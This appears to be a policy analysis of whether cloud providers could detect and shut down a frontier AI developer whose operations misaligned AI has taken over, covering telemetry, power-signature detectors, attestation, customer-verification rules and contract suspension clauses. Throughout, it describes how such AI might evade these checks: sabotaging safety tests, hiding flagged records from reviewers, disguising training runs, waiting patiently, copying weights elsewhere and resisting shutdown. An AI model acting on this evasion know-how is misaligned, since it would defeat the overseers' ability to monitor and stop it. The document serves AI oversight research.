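Heim and colleagues had in mind customers who either follow rules or break them. The leaders of a compromised developer may fit neither description, because they may sincerely believe that everything is in order. The table separates the parts of each role that would still work from the parts that need an honest customer who knows what its AI is doing. This division is an inference from Heim and colleagues' account.

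| Role | Still works if AI controls the customer | Needs an honest and well-informed customer |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | locks, firewalls, barriers between tenants | protection of the customer's own accounts |
| Record keeper | the provider's records of machines and hours used | the customer's records of what the work was for |
| Verifier | estimates of the amount and general type of computing | statements of purpose, answers to questions |
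| Enforcer | stopping machines, closing accounts, cutting network links | warnings, fines, promises to correct a problem |

The checks that still work when the developer is compromised are mostly physical or rely on information the provider gathers itself. A customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented, because the provider assigned them. Firewalls are useful too, although Heim and colleagues discuss them mainly as a defense against thieves. A provider can also use them to block traffic leaving a cluster, which would matter if the AI tried to copy its weights elsewhere.

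Identity checks would do almost nothing, because they are meant to expose a criminal or a sanctioned company using a false name, and a compromised Anthropic would be using its real one. It might also comply with every regulation. If AI sabotaged the safety tests on a new model, the developer could still report its computing use accurately, submit the test results on time and receive permission to continue.

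Questioning the customer could even do harm. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider investigate further when it cannot confidently classify a job, which may include asking the customer to justify it. At a compromised developer, AI might draft the reply, and the question would warn it that someone was suspicious. A provider would do better to check the answer with people it could reach outside the developer's email and chat systems.

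Heim and colleagues consider customers who try to deceive their provider. A customer might disguise a training run by using the chips in an unusual way, but this wastes computing power, and the waste could be too expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars. Cost is a weaker deterrent when an AI is pursuing its own ends with a company's money. The waste would matter to the AI only if it ran short of computing power or the developer's finance staff noticed.

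A customer might also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the whole. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult for a training run. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if a rule set its limit slightly above the largest current run, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it. Anthropic has at least eight, which is close to that number, but its smaller providers could not take an equal share, and the parts of a training run must exchange data constantly. Copies of a finished model do not have to exchange data this way, so AI could spread many working copies across every provider, and each provider would see only ordinary use.

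The proposal also requires the provider to be somewhat independent of its customer. Heim and colleagues warn that close financial ties, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, give both companies a reason to collude on false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Even without collusion, false reports might result if a compromised developer's provider preferred to believe good news.

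### Why an outsider might succeed where the staff fail

The developer's own employees supervise most of their AI through other AI, so they may miss trouble even though they know the company's aims better than a cloud partner does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* collects figures that Anthropic has released about its own work. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time, and by November Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. After AI filters and summarizes the flagged records, people read about 50 of them, which is less than one in every million records that the agents produce.

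The monitoring could still work despite these numbers, since a good filter could show people the worst 50 cases every week. But if the AI doing the filtering were also misaligned, it could leave out the cases that mattered, and the staff would have no easy way to know. Hiring more reviewers would help only if they could see records the AI had not chosen. Companies also have a reason to reduce human review further, since Anthropic found that Claude's working sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

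A cloud provider is separate from the developer it hosts. Its employees report to their own managers and get their information from meters and logs that the developer does not run. They also use separate credentials, so an AI with every password at Anthropic would still be locked out of Amazon's control plane. Because the provider physically holds the machines, it can halt a cluster without understanding what the AI is doing, persuading it to stop or asking the developer's executives for permission.

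A cloud provider knows much less about the work than the developer does. An engineer at the developer might recognize that nobody had asked for a certain experiment, while the provider would see only that the chips were busy. But the provider could still act on a warning from the developer's staff. Suppose that some of Anthropic's engineers found that AI had locked them out of a research cluster. They could call Amazon and ask it to disconnect the machines, and Amazon would not have to detect anything itself. This is the most convincing case for cloud providers as a check, but it requires someone at the developer to realize what has happened and someone at the provider to believe them.

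### The objection from patience

A capable AI would know that its developer's cloud providers could switch it off, so it might do nothing suspicious until that no longer mattered. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are, but does not find this very reassuring. He expects that misaligned AI systems would spend most of their time "mostly behaving themselves" while companies gave them more computing power and responsibility, much as a population might avoid hopeless uprisings and wait until it could win.

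Karnofsky suggests several ways AI might avoid being shut down in the meantime. It could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers and buying property on its behalf. It could also find security holes in a company's servers and fake signs of useful work, so that the company unknowingly hosted the AI's real operations. Once the AI had even one safe site, a cloud provider could cut off the developer without stopping the AI.

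If this is right, providers would lose the power to act before they saw a reason to use it. A strong check might even lead the AI to wait, because it would make acting early less likely to succeed.

The reply is that waiting is dangerous for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training may change an AI's goals, and that its developer may modify it or abandon it for a better model. The AI has to weigh these risks against its improving chances of success. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance now and would have a 20 percent chance in a year. Waiting makes sense if the risk of retraining, replacement or discovery during that year is below 75 percent. If its chance would rise only from 60 to 65 percent, a risk of 8 percent would make waiting a mistake. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk of waiting gives a weak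 AI little reason to act early and gives much more reason to one that is already likely to succeed.

Being replaced by a newer model may be the largest of these risks. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a company that trains a new model each year, and only the third is able to escape. The first model gains from waiting only if the third shares its goals. The first would have to know how to shape the second model's goals, get the opportunity, and do it without the monitors noticing. The second would then have to do the same to the third. An AI might also care only about the near future. If its goals extended six months ahead and it could not escape for a year, it would gain nothing by waiting.

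In *Making deals with early schemers*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that an AI too weak to seize power should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. The AI might well fail to pass on its own goals to them, since it would have to work in secret and its developer failed to give it the intended goals even while working openly. Redwood Research therefore suggests offering such an AI a deal, such as money for a cause it cares about, in return for revealing its misalignment and helping to make later models safe.

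However, these drawbacks would not deter every AI from waiting. Carlsmith describes one that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make about a dozen before its developers caught and retrained it, or accept a tiny chance of making 10<sup>70</sup> after a takeover. If it valued every paperclip equally, it would wait for that chance. An AI would also lose less by waiting at a badly compromised developer, where it might help decide how the company trained the next model and when it retired the old one. The reply is therefore strongest while people still control training and weakest in the extreme case where AI controls most of the company.

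People can still be in danger even if waiting does not benefit the AI. In Redwood Research's fictional example, a misaligned model finds security flaws in its data center but never tries to seize control, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages some safety research, however. A more capable model replaces it within the year, and the new model's release leads to an AI takeover.

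The evidence on discovery is mixed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's normal models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned, so an AI might wait a long time without failing a test. But some AI agents have already shown little patience by trying to hack government websites and outside companies. One commenter on the forum post expected some early systems to act too soon because they would reason badly about when to wait. Another replied that any system with a real chance of taking over would probably reason well. The hacking attempts fit the first view, but the agents were pursuing narrow tasks and had little prospect of taking over anything.

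Cloud providers can therefore still serve as a check, but the objection from patience limits what they can achieve. They have their best chance against AI that acts early, through poor judgment or because it expects to be replaced. Against a more patient AI, they would have to keep control of the machines for years and watch for attempts to escape that control, even when the developer seemed to be working normally.

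### Where the two cases part

People on both sides can agree that AI inside a compromised developer would have the company's authority, and that cloud providers control the machines beneath it. They disagree about what would happen next, and the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. **Sight:** Could a provider distinguish a compromised developer from one that was merely growing fast?
2. **Speed:** Could providers halt the machines before the AI moved its weights or its work elsewhere?
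3. **Step-in:** If switching the machines off were not enough, could a provider take control of the developer's machines, data or models?
4. **Willingness:** Would a provider act on uncertain evidence against a customer that had promised it more than $100 billion?
5. **Independence:** Would the provider's judgment remain its own if its staff relied on the same AI that they might have to stop?

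## What a cloud provider can see and audit

A cloud provider always knows how many machines a developer rents, but it normally doesn't know what each one is doing. It collects data to bill correctly, keep the equipment running and catch fraud. To spot a compromised developer, the provider's staff would have to use the same data to find signs of work that the developer's leaders had not approved.

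### What providers record by default

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with large and small companies to examine what providers collect. Providers keep names, payment details and login addresses, and records of which hardware each customer used and for how long. They measure the power a cluster draws and the traffic between its servers, mainly to find faults, and they meter the data entering and leaving. Some also record how busy each chip is and how fast it reads from memory.

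Cloud providers also learn some details from support tickets. A developer that wants help with a slow network link may have to say which servers were working together and when the trouble began.

Providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or model weights. They also do not see the prompts that a developer's staff and AI agents send to a model running on rented machines. AWS handles prompts on Bedrock, where it runs the model itself, but those come from AWS's customers and reveal little about the developer's research. The provider's records show a job's purpose only if the developer states it.

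From even the simplest of these records, chips and hours, a provider can estimate the most computation a developer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the time, and by the share of top speed that real work achieves. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At a third of that speed, 40,000 of them would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. A provider can therefore rule out such a run on a much smaller cluster. It cannot confirm one on a larger cluster, because the same chips might have spent the 90 days on small experiments or on answering customers.

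### When the developer rents a whole cluster

When a developer rents machines by the hour, the provider's billing records show how its use rises and falls. They don't show this for a cluster reserved for two years, because the developer pays for the whole cluster even when it is idle.

The provider also loses most of its view from inside the servers. On bare metal, the usual programs for reading a chip's internal counters run on the developer's operating system. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that outsiders cannot trust such readings alone, because they come from software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only its own programs, from a hardware operator, who controls all the software on the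 machine. A developer with a bare-metal cluster is between the two, because it controls nearly all the software but another company owns the building.

In other respects a whole cluster is easier to watch, because no other tenant's work is mixed in with the developer's. The provider can measure the electricity entering the developer's halls and the data leaving them, using equipment the developer never touches. The table compares the two arrangements, though its last two columns are partly an inference from how the machines work.

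| Information | Developer shares servers with other tenants | Developer rents a whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours billed | shows changes in use | shows only what the developer reserved |
| Power | mixed with other tenants' | separate for each hall |
| Network traffic | yes, by virtual machine | yes, at switches the provider runs |
| How busy each chip is | some providers | mostly through the developer's own software |
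| Code, weights, purpose | no | no |

### Telling training from inference

Most research on identifying a customer's work from outside is about distinguishing training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. The two use electricity differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results and adjust the model's weights, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

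Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. It wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the other work as training. They also spent five rounds improving the classifier against training they had disguised as something else.

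Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by a single H200 chip with a probe clamped around its power cables, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. From five seconds of current, their classifier could usually identify what kind of work the chip was doing, even with models it had not been trained on. The easiest step to recognize was the weight update, which never happens during inference.

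A provider is unlikely to put a power probe on every chip, but it already meters power for whole halls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether hall-level readings are enough to detect AI training. Their method tracks the rhythm of training in the power draw as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two readings a second. They ran it on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

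| Study | Signal | Tested on | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own readings | nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight at once | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on the power cables | one chip, 17 models | 97 percent accuracy | at least 98 percent, with an extra rule for the hardest case |
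| Kimpson and colleagues | power of a whole facility | simulation | at least 96 percent of training found, with 1 percent false alarms | at least 87 percent of runs found within a day |

Disguise also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

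These results are encouraging for a provider that wants to know whether a cluster is training a large model. They are less certain to hold for frontier developers, whose clusters have thousands of times as many chips as the largest real test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge, and that the distinction may matter less as models gain more ability from the computing they use while answering. Much recent training already consists of a model producing long answers, which is inference, followed by short updates to its weights.

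### Telling authorized work from unauthorized work

Most of these studies assume a treaty that forbids large training runs, so detecting one proves a violation. But Anthropic and OpenAI train models every day. If AI at one of them started a secret training run, a perfect detector would report training on a cluster rented for training. If the AI ran extra copies of a finished model, the detector would report inference, which is also normal.

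Training and inference differ physically, but an unauthorized job may be physically identical to an authorized one. Both could run the same program on the same chips with the same data, and differ only in whether someone entitled to approve the job had done so. Because no meter can measure approval, the provider needs a list of approved work to compare with its measurements.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a way to compare a running job with an approved one. An inspector reviews the approved job's code and records the chip's power draw while the job runs. For later checks, the inspector needs only new power readings, which should stay close to the recording.

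Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 chip with a small language model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of work the operator had declared it would do (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), with no examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training within ordinary inference. The detector found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

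An alarm in this system means that the chip did something undeclared. The detector responded just as strongly to undeclared scientific computing as to training. That is closer to what a cloud provider needs, because nobody has to predict what kind of work a misaligned AI would choose.

The method would be much harder to apply to a frontier developer. Kimpson's chip had three kinds of declared work, while a research organization starts thousands of different experiments and changes them constantly. Each one would need a recording or some other description. Recordings also vary from day to day, and a reference made in a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, so Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions.

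False alarms would multiply too. One every 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A provider could reduce the number by comparing all the chips on a job, since they should behave alike. It would still need people, or trustworthy software, to investigate the remaining alarms.

The most serious difficulty is that if AI inside a compromised developer writes the declaration of approved jobs, it can include its own jobs and the detector will accept them. Kimpson found a similar weakness in the recordings. When the reference recordings included training, the detector could miss later training while raising no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working normally. People whom the AI cannot impersonate or overrule would have to approve the list and witness the recordings.

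With such a list, a provider could also compare the chip-hours used with the total for approved jobs, a simpler check that needs no power signatures. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips is busy for a month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, while the approved jobs add up to 7 million. The unexplained 200,000 chip-hours equal about 280 chips running all month. They might come from crashed jobs, bad estimates or work that nobody approved. This check could expose a large diversion, but a diversion of one percent would probably be smaller than ordinary bookkeeping errors.

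### Confidential computing and attestation

Developers have good reasons to keep their providers from seeing more. A model's weights are worth a great deal, and the provider may sell a competing model. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a tenant's data and code unreadable to the provider even while the chips are working on them. It depends on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. For a developer's weights, the process works roughly as follows:

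1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and publishes a certificate with which others can check its signatures.
2. When a protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key. The result is the attestation.
4. The developer's key server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
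5. If both are correct, the key server sends the key over a connection that only the protected machine can read.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the hardware prevents the provider's hypervisor and staff from reading them there.

This hardware protects the weights from a dishonest employee or an intruder at the cloud provider. The provider can still measure power and traffic and switch the machine off, but it can't look inside, even if it has good reason to suspect that something is wrong. If the developer is compromised, AI may control the key server and decide which programs receive the weights. The same hardware would then hide the AI's work from the provider.

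Attestation can restore some of the provider's visibility, because the provider can ask for the signed statement too. The provider might refuse to connect a machine to the network unless the fingerprint matches a program that people at both companies have reviewed. It would then know which program was running without seeing the weights or the prompts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could also use attestation to prove it had run a particular safety test on a model, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated such methods in production.

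This works best for programs that rarely change and do only one thing, such as software that serves a finished model to customers. It works poorly for research, where engineers and AI agents rewrite code many times a day. A fingerprint also doesn't show what someone is using a program for. If the approved program can run any code it receives, as many research tools can, its fingerprint reveals little about what it is doing. And if AI both wrote and reviewed the program, a matching fingerprint would prove only that the machine was running what the AI had prepared.

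*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes the confidential computing products that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell, all of which shut the provider's own staff out of customers' data. Amazon's staff have a short list of maintenance commands, none of which can reach that data. Google advertises its version specifically for AI work. Nvidia built the protection into the H100 chip, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend it across a rack of 72 chips. One such rack is enough to run a large model that answers requests, but a frontier training run uses many racks at once.

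Apple uses attestation to let outsiders check what software its servers run. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, processes AI requests from iPhones on Apple's servers. Apple publishes the fingerprints of the server software, and a phone will not send data to a server whose attestation doesn't match. A cloud provider could use the same technique to check a developer, but it may be harder to apply there because Apple's servers run only a small set of programs that Apple chose in advance.

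### Rules on customers and training runs

A government could require providers to find out more. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States borrow the rule that banks must verify who their clients are. Cloud companies would check the identity of any customer whose computing exceeded a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can withdraw rented computing at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

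Customer identity checks would not expose a compromised developer, but they could help if the AI tried to spread. Egan and Heim note that an AI system might seek computing power to copy itself, and that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An AI that tried to rent computing power under an invented name would then have to get past an identity check.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The duty to report depended on what the provider knew, and the proposal did not require providers to search for such training. But according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024),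 knowledge included willful blindness, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not looking.

The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders, one from the end of Donald Trump's first term and one from Joe Biden in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that fall Lu still described the rule as a draft.

Since then the government has mostly regulated cloud access through export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that officials have attached customer checks to individual export licenses and agreements with other countries. For example, a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

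A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, said the new rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

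All these measures concern foreign customers. They give Amazon no duty to find out what Anthropic is training, or to tell anyone.

### The privacy objection

A rule that did cover American developers would raise constitutional questions. Lu argues that the government could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, by making providers read customers' encrypted data. The amendment normally applies only to the government, but a company that searches mainly on the government's behalf can count as its agent. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their work and use confidential computing have a strong claim to expect privacy.

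Lu also raises a First Amendment objection on behalf of the providers. Courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, so an order to write decryption software might violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak. An order to judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous might have the same problem, because the company would have to state an opinion rather than a fact.

The objection is much weaker for data that providers already hold. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial, since the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and similar records the same way. Egan and Heim similarly argue that their scheme requires no sacrifice of privacy because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. Providers also already hold most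 of the power and traffic measurements that could help find unauthorized work.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot by itself create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu replies that courts have since given digital data stronger protection than Kerr expected, especially in decisions on mobile phones.

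A voluntary audit may be on firmer legal ground than a compulsory one, because consent would avoid much of the dispute. Courts disagree about whether a person who clicks through terms of service has agreed to a search, but Anthropic and Amazon negotiate contracts with lawyers on both sides. If a developer agreed in writing that its provider could inspect certain records or machines, and the provider did so to protect its own business, a constitutional objection would be hard to sustain.

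### Audit rights

The nearest thing to an audit right in the standard terms is a narrow power to investigate. Lu notes that AWS's acceptable use policy forbids illegal, fraudulent and seriously harmful activity and lets AWS investigate suspected violations. AWS must therefore suspect a violation before it can investigate. It also promises not to access customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, so it might have to rely on usage records alone. An AI that secretly ran its own experiments might not violate the policy, at least until it harmed someone.

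Any stronger right would probably be in separately negotiated hosting contracts, and Anthropic did not file its contracts with the three hyperscalers. A useful clause would let the provider pick running jobs at random and ask a named person at the developer, face to face, who approved each one and why. It would also give the provider regular access to the list of approved work, so that asking to see the list would not reveal that the provider suspected something.

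### A test with staged jobs

Amazon and Anthropic could find out how much a provider can see by staging unauthorized work. A few people at each company would agree on some harmless training and inference jobs and tell nobody else. Anthropic's people would start the jobs at random times on rented machines without adding them to the list of approved work. Amazon's analysts, working as usual, would try to report when each job ran and on which machines.

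As a control, the organizers should run a nearly identical job with approval for every staged one. If the analysts flagged both equally often, they would be detecting unusual work rather than unauthorized work. The organizers should also count false alarms over several ordinary weeks, because analysts could catch every staged job by flagging everything.

Job size matters most, because analysts might easily find a job on 10,000 chips and never notice one on 80. Each size therefore needs its own result. If analysts found all of 20 staged jobs of a given size, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. Finding all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5 percent.

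The companies should run the test at least twice, first with only the provider's own data and then with the approved list added. The studies of power draw suggest that analysts would do poorly the first time, because the staged jobs would look like ordinary research, and much better the second time, at least on large jobs. If so, a provider can find unauthorized work only while someone the AI does not control keeps the list honestly.

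The test would also have to continue after a good result. Kimpson's detector flagged every sample of known training when it was working, but only 0.17 percent when it had a faulty reference. In both cases, it raised no alarms during normal text generation. Without regular staged jobs, Amazon could not tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the developer had nothing to hide or that the monitor had stopped working.

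## Whether a provider could cut a developer off in time

If a cloud provider learned that AI had taken over part of a developer, it would have to act before the AI could move its weights or its work elsewhere. The commands to cut the developer off take minutes. Most of the delay would come from people having to believe the warning, find someone with the authority to act on it, and get the developer's other suppliers to cut it off too.

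### The steps of a cut-off

A provider can revoke a tenant's credentials, isolate its network, stop its machines or cut their power. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give people and programs access to an account. Without them, the tenant can no longer start machines or change settings through the control plane, but programs already running carry on. On a bare-metal cluster, the developer also creates its own logins, which the provider cannot revoke. Revoking credentials can also fail because the AI holds some that no human knows about, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper on emergency shutdowns.

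The provider's engineers isolate the network by blocking traffic at switches that the developer does not control. Copies of the AI inside the cluster keep running, but they can't send weights out, take instructions or reach customers. The engineers can undo the block within minutes if the alarm was false, and the machines' memory stays intact for investigators.

Stopping the machines ends the AI's work on them. The provider does this through the hypervisor or, on bare metal, through each server's management processor. The developer loses any training progress since the last checkpoint, the periodic copy from which a run can resume after a fault. Investigators also lose the contents of memory, which may include the best evidence of what the AI was doing.

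Cutting the power works even if the AI has tampered with the management processors. But it may also shut down storage, cooling and other tenants' machines in the same hall, and a large cluster may take days to restart.

| Step | Who can order it | Time once ordered | What the AI can still do | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | the provider's security staff | minutes | run existing programs, send data out | new jobs and software updates |
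| Isolate the network | the provider's network engineers | minutes | compute inside the cluster | every service that the cluster provides |
| Stop the machines | the provider's operations staff | minutes to an hour | nothing on those machines | unsaved work, evidence in memory |
| Remove the power | whoever operates the building | minutes to hours | nothing in that hall | possibly storage, cooling and other tenants |

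The times are estimates for a provider whose staff are on duty and know the procedure. They suggest closing the network first. If the provider revoked credentials first, the AI might notice while its machines could still send data. Once the network was closed, the provider could revoke credentials and decide at less risk whether to stop the machines.

Isolating a cluster that serves Claude would interrupt customers whose requests it was handling, at least until Anthropic's software moved those requests to another supplier. Amazon Bedrock would probably keep working, because AWS runs Bedrock's copies of Claude in its own accounts. A research cluster has no outside users, so isolating it would mainly leave chips idle. Mirae Asset Securities estimated a price of about $3 per chip per hour for Colossus 1. At that price, an idle cluster of 100,000 chips would waste about $300,000 an hour. This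 is small compared with these companies' contracts, so a provider could afford several false alarms a year.

Cutting the electricity from outside the building is much less reliable. Data centers have batteries and generators to keep running when the grid fails, and the US government now counts on this backup power. In July 2026 the Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators during a heat wave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Disconnecting a compromised developer's data center from the grid might therefore only start its generators. The building's operator, unlike the utility, can also switch off the generators.

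Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop an AI by cutting its power. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. If officials tried to force a network disconnection instead, they might have to reach many companies, and the AI could use any path they missed. A cloud provider avoids much of this difficulty because it already runs the switches around the developer's cluster. Their white paper's main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm runs on leased equipment, which would be harder to find than a frontier developer's clusters.

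### Ending, suspending and reclaiming

A provider's engineers can carry out these steps whatever the contract says. The contract affects whether the provider would be liable for the damage, and so how long its lawyers might delay the engineers. Three legal powers matter. Termination ends the contract, usually after a period of notice. Suspension halts the service while the contract stays in force. A right to reclaim capacity lets the provider take machines back, for its own use or for another customer.

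Terminating the contract is nearly useless in an emergency because it requires notice. The developer, and therefore the AI, would learn from that notice the date by which the AI had to move elsewhere.

Suspension suits this purpose much better, and the hyperscalers' standard public terms allow it. AWS's customer agreement lets AWS suspend an account immediately upon notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers' systems, or could expose AWS to liability. Google Cloud's terms allow immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes that a customer's use could harm its network or other customers, or if it suspects that an outsider has gained access. Microsoft normally promises reasonable notice, except when it needs to act immediately.

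These clauses suit a customer whose hacked account is attacking other people. They would cover a compromised developer whose AI was breaking into other tenants' machines, but it is less clear whether they would cover an AI secretly running its own experiments on computers the developer had paid for. AWS's wording is probably broad enough, because an AI that had escaped its developer's control would pose a security risk to third parties. Google's clause on unauthorized access might not apply, since the AI would be using accounts the developer had given it. The largest developers also negotiate their own contracts, which may narrow or widen the standard terms.

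The public information about Anthropic's contracts mostly concerns Anthropic's right to leave. Zinner reports that Anthropic can cancel undelivered Microsoft capacity, but can otherwise end its agreements with Amazon, Google or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. These terms do not specify when Amazon or Microsoft may suspend service, and a contract that Anthropic cannot cancel may still let Amazon shut down the machines the same day.

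The limits on Anthropic's exit affect a cut-off in two ways. AI inside a compromised Anthropic could not easily drop a provider that had become suspicious, although it could leave that provider's machines idle and move the work elsewhere. And if Amazon suspended service without good grounds and refused to restore it, Anthropic might claim a serious breach and abandon a minimum commitment of $110 billion. A short suspension would carry less of this risk because Amazon could restore service within the time allowed for fixing a breach, which is another reason to begin with a step that engineers can quickly reverse.

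### The dispute over Colossus

Only one supplier's owner has publicly claimed the right to take computing back from Anthropic because of what its AI does. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns Colossus 1, called Anthropic "evil" three months before leasing it the site in May 2026. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces posts in which Musk explained his change of mind. He said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

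Reporters could not confirm that the contract contains such a right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found nothing about it in the press release. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, pointed out that Musk had given no threshold for harm to humanity, so the decision might be his alone. Willison made the same point and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

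SpaceX and Musk also gave different accounts of the contract's length. SpaceX's prospectus of May 20 described a three-year term that either side could end on 90 days' notice. On May 28 Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight," according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Musk also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp."

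Four days later SpaceX amended its prospectus. The new wording, which Malik (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, let either side give 90 days' notice only after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the earliest date the deal could end. Taken literally, however, his words would add another 90 days.

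The companies have since replaced those terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's filings with the prospectus Anthropic published in October. By then the companies had two agreements, one that neither side could cancel before January 2027 and another that neither could cancel before March 2027. After those dates, cancelling either agreement required 90 days' notice.

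| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Terms | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's prospectus | 90 days' notice | early August 2026 |
| May 28 | Musk's posts, taken literally | 180 days, then 90 days' notice | about the end of January 2027 |
| June 1 | SpaceX's amended prospectus | three months, then 90 days' notice | early November 2026 |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus | fixed until January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice | early April and late May 2027 |

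Ending the deal has come to take longer as the deal has grown. In December 2026 SpaceX could not end either agreement by notice until the following spring, unless the contracts contain exceptions that neither company has described.

The contracts could settle whether a right to reclaim exists, but SpaceX has not filed them. When Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it explained that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes a similar arrangement with Google, which agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs and to which SpaceX can give notice after the end of 2026.

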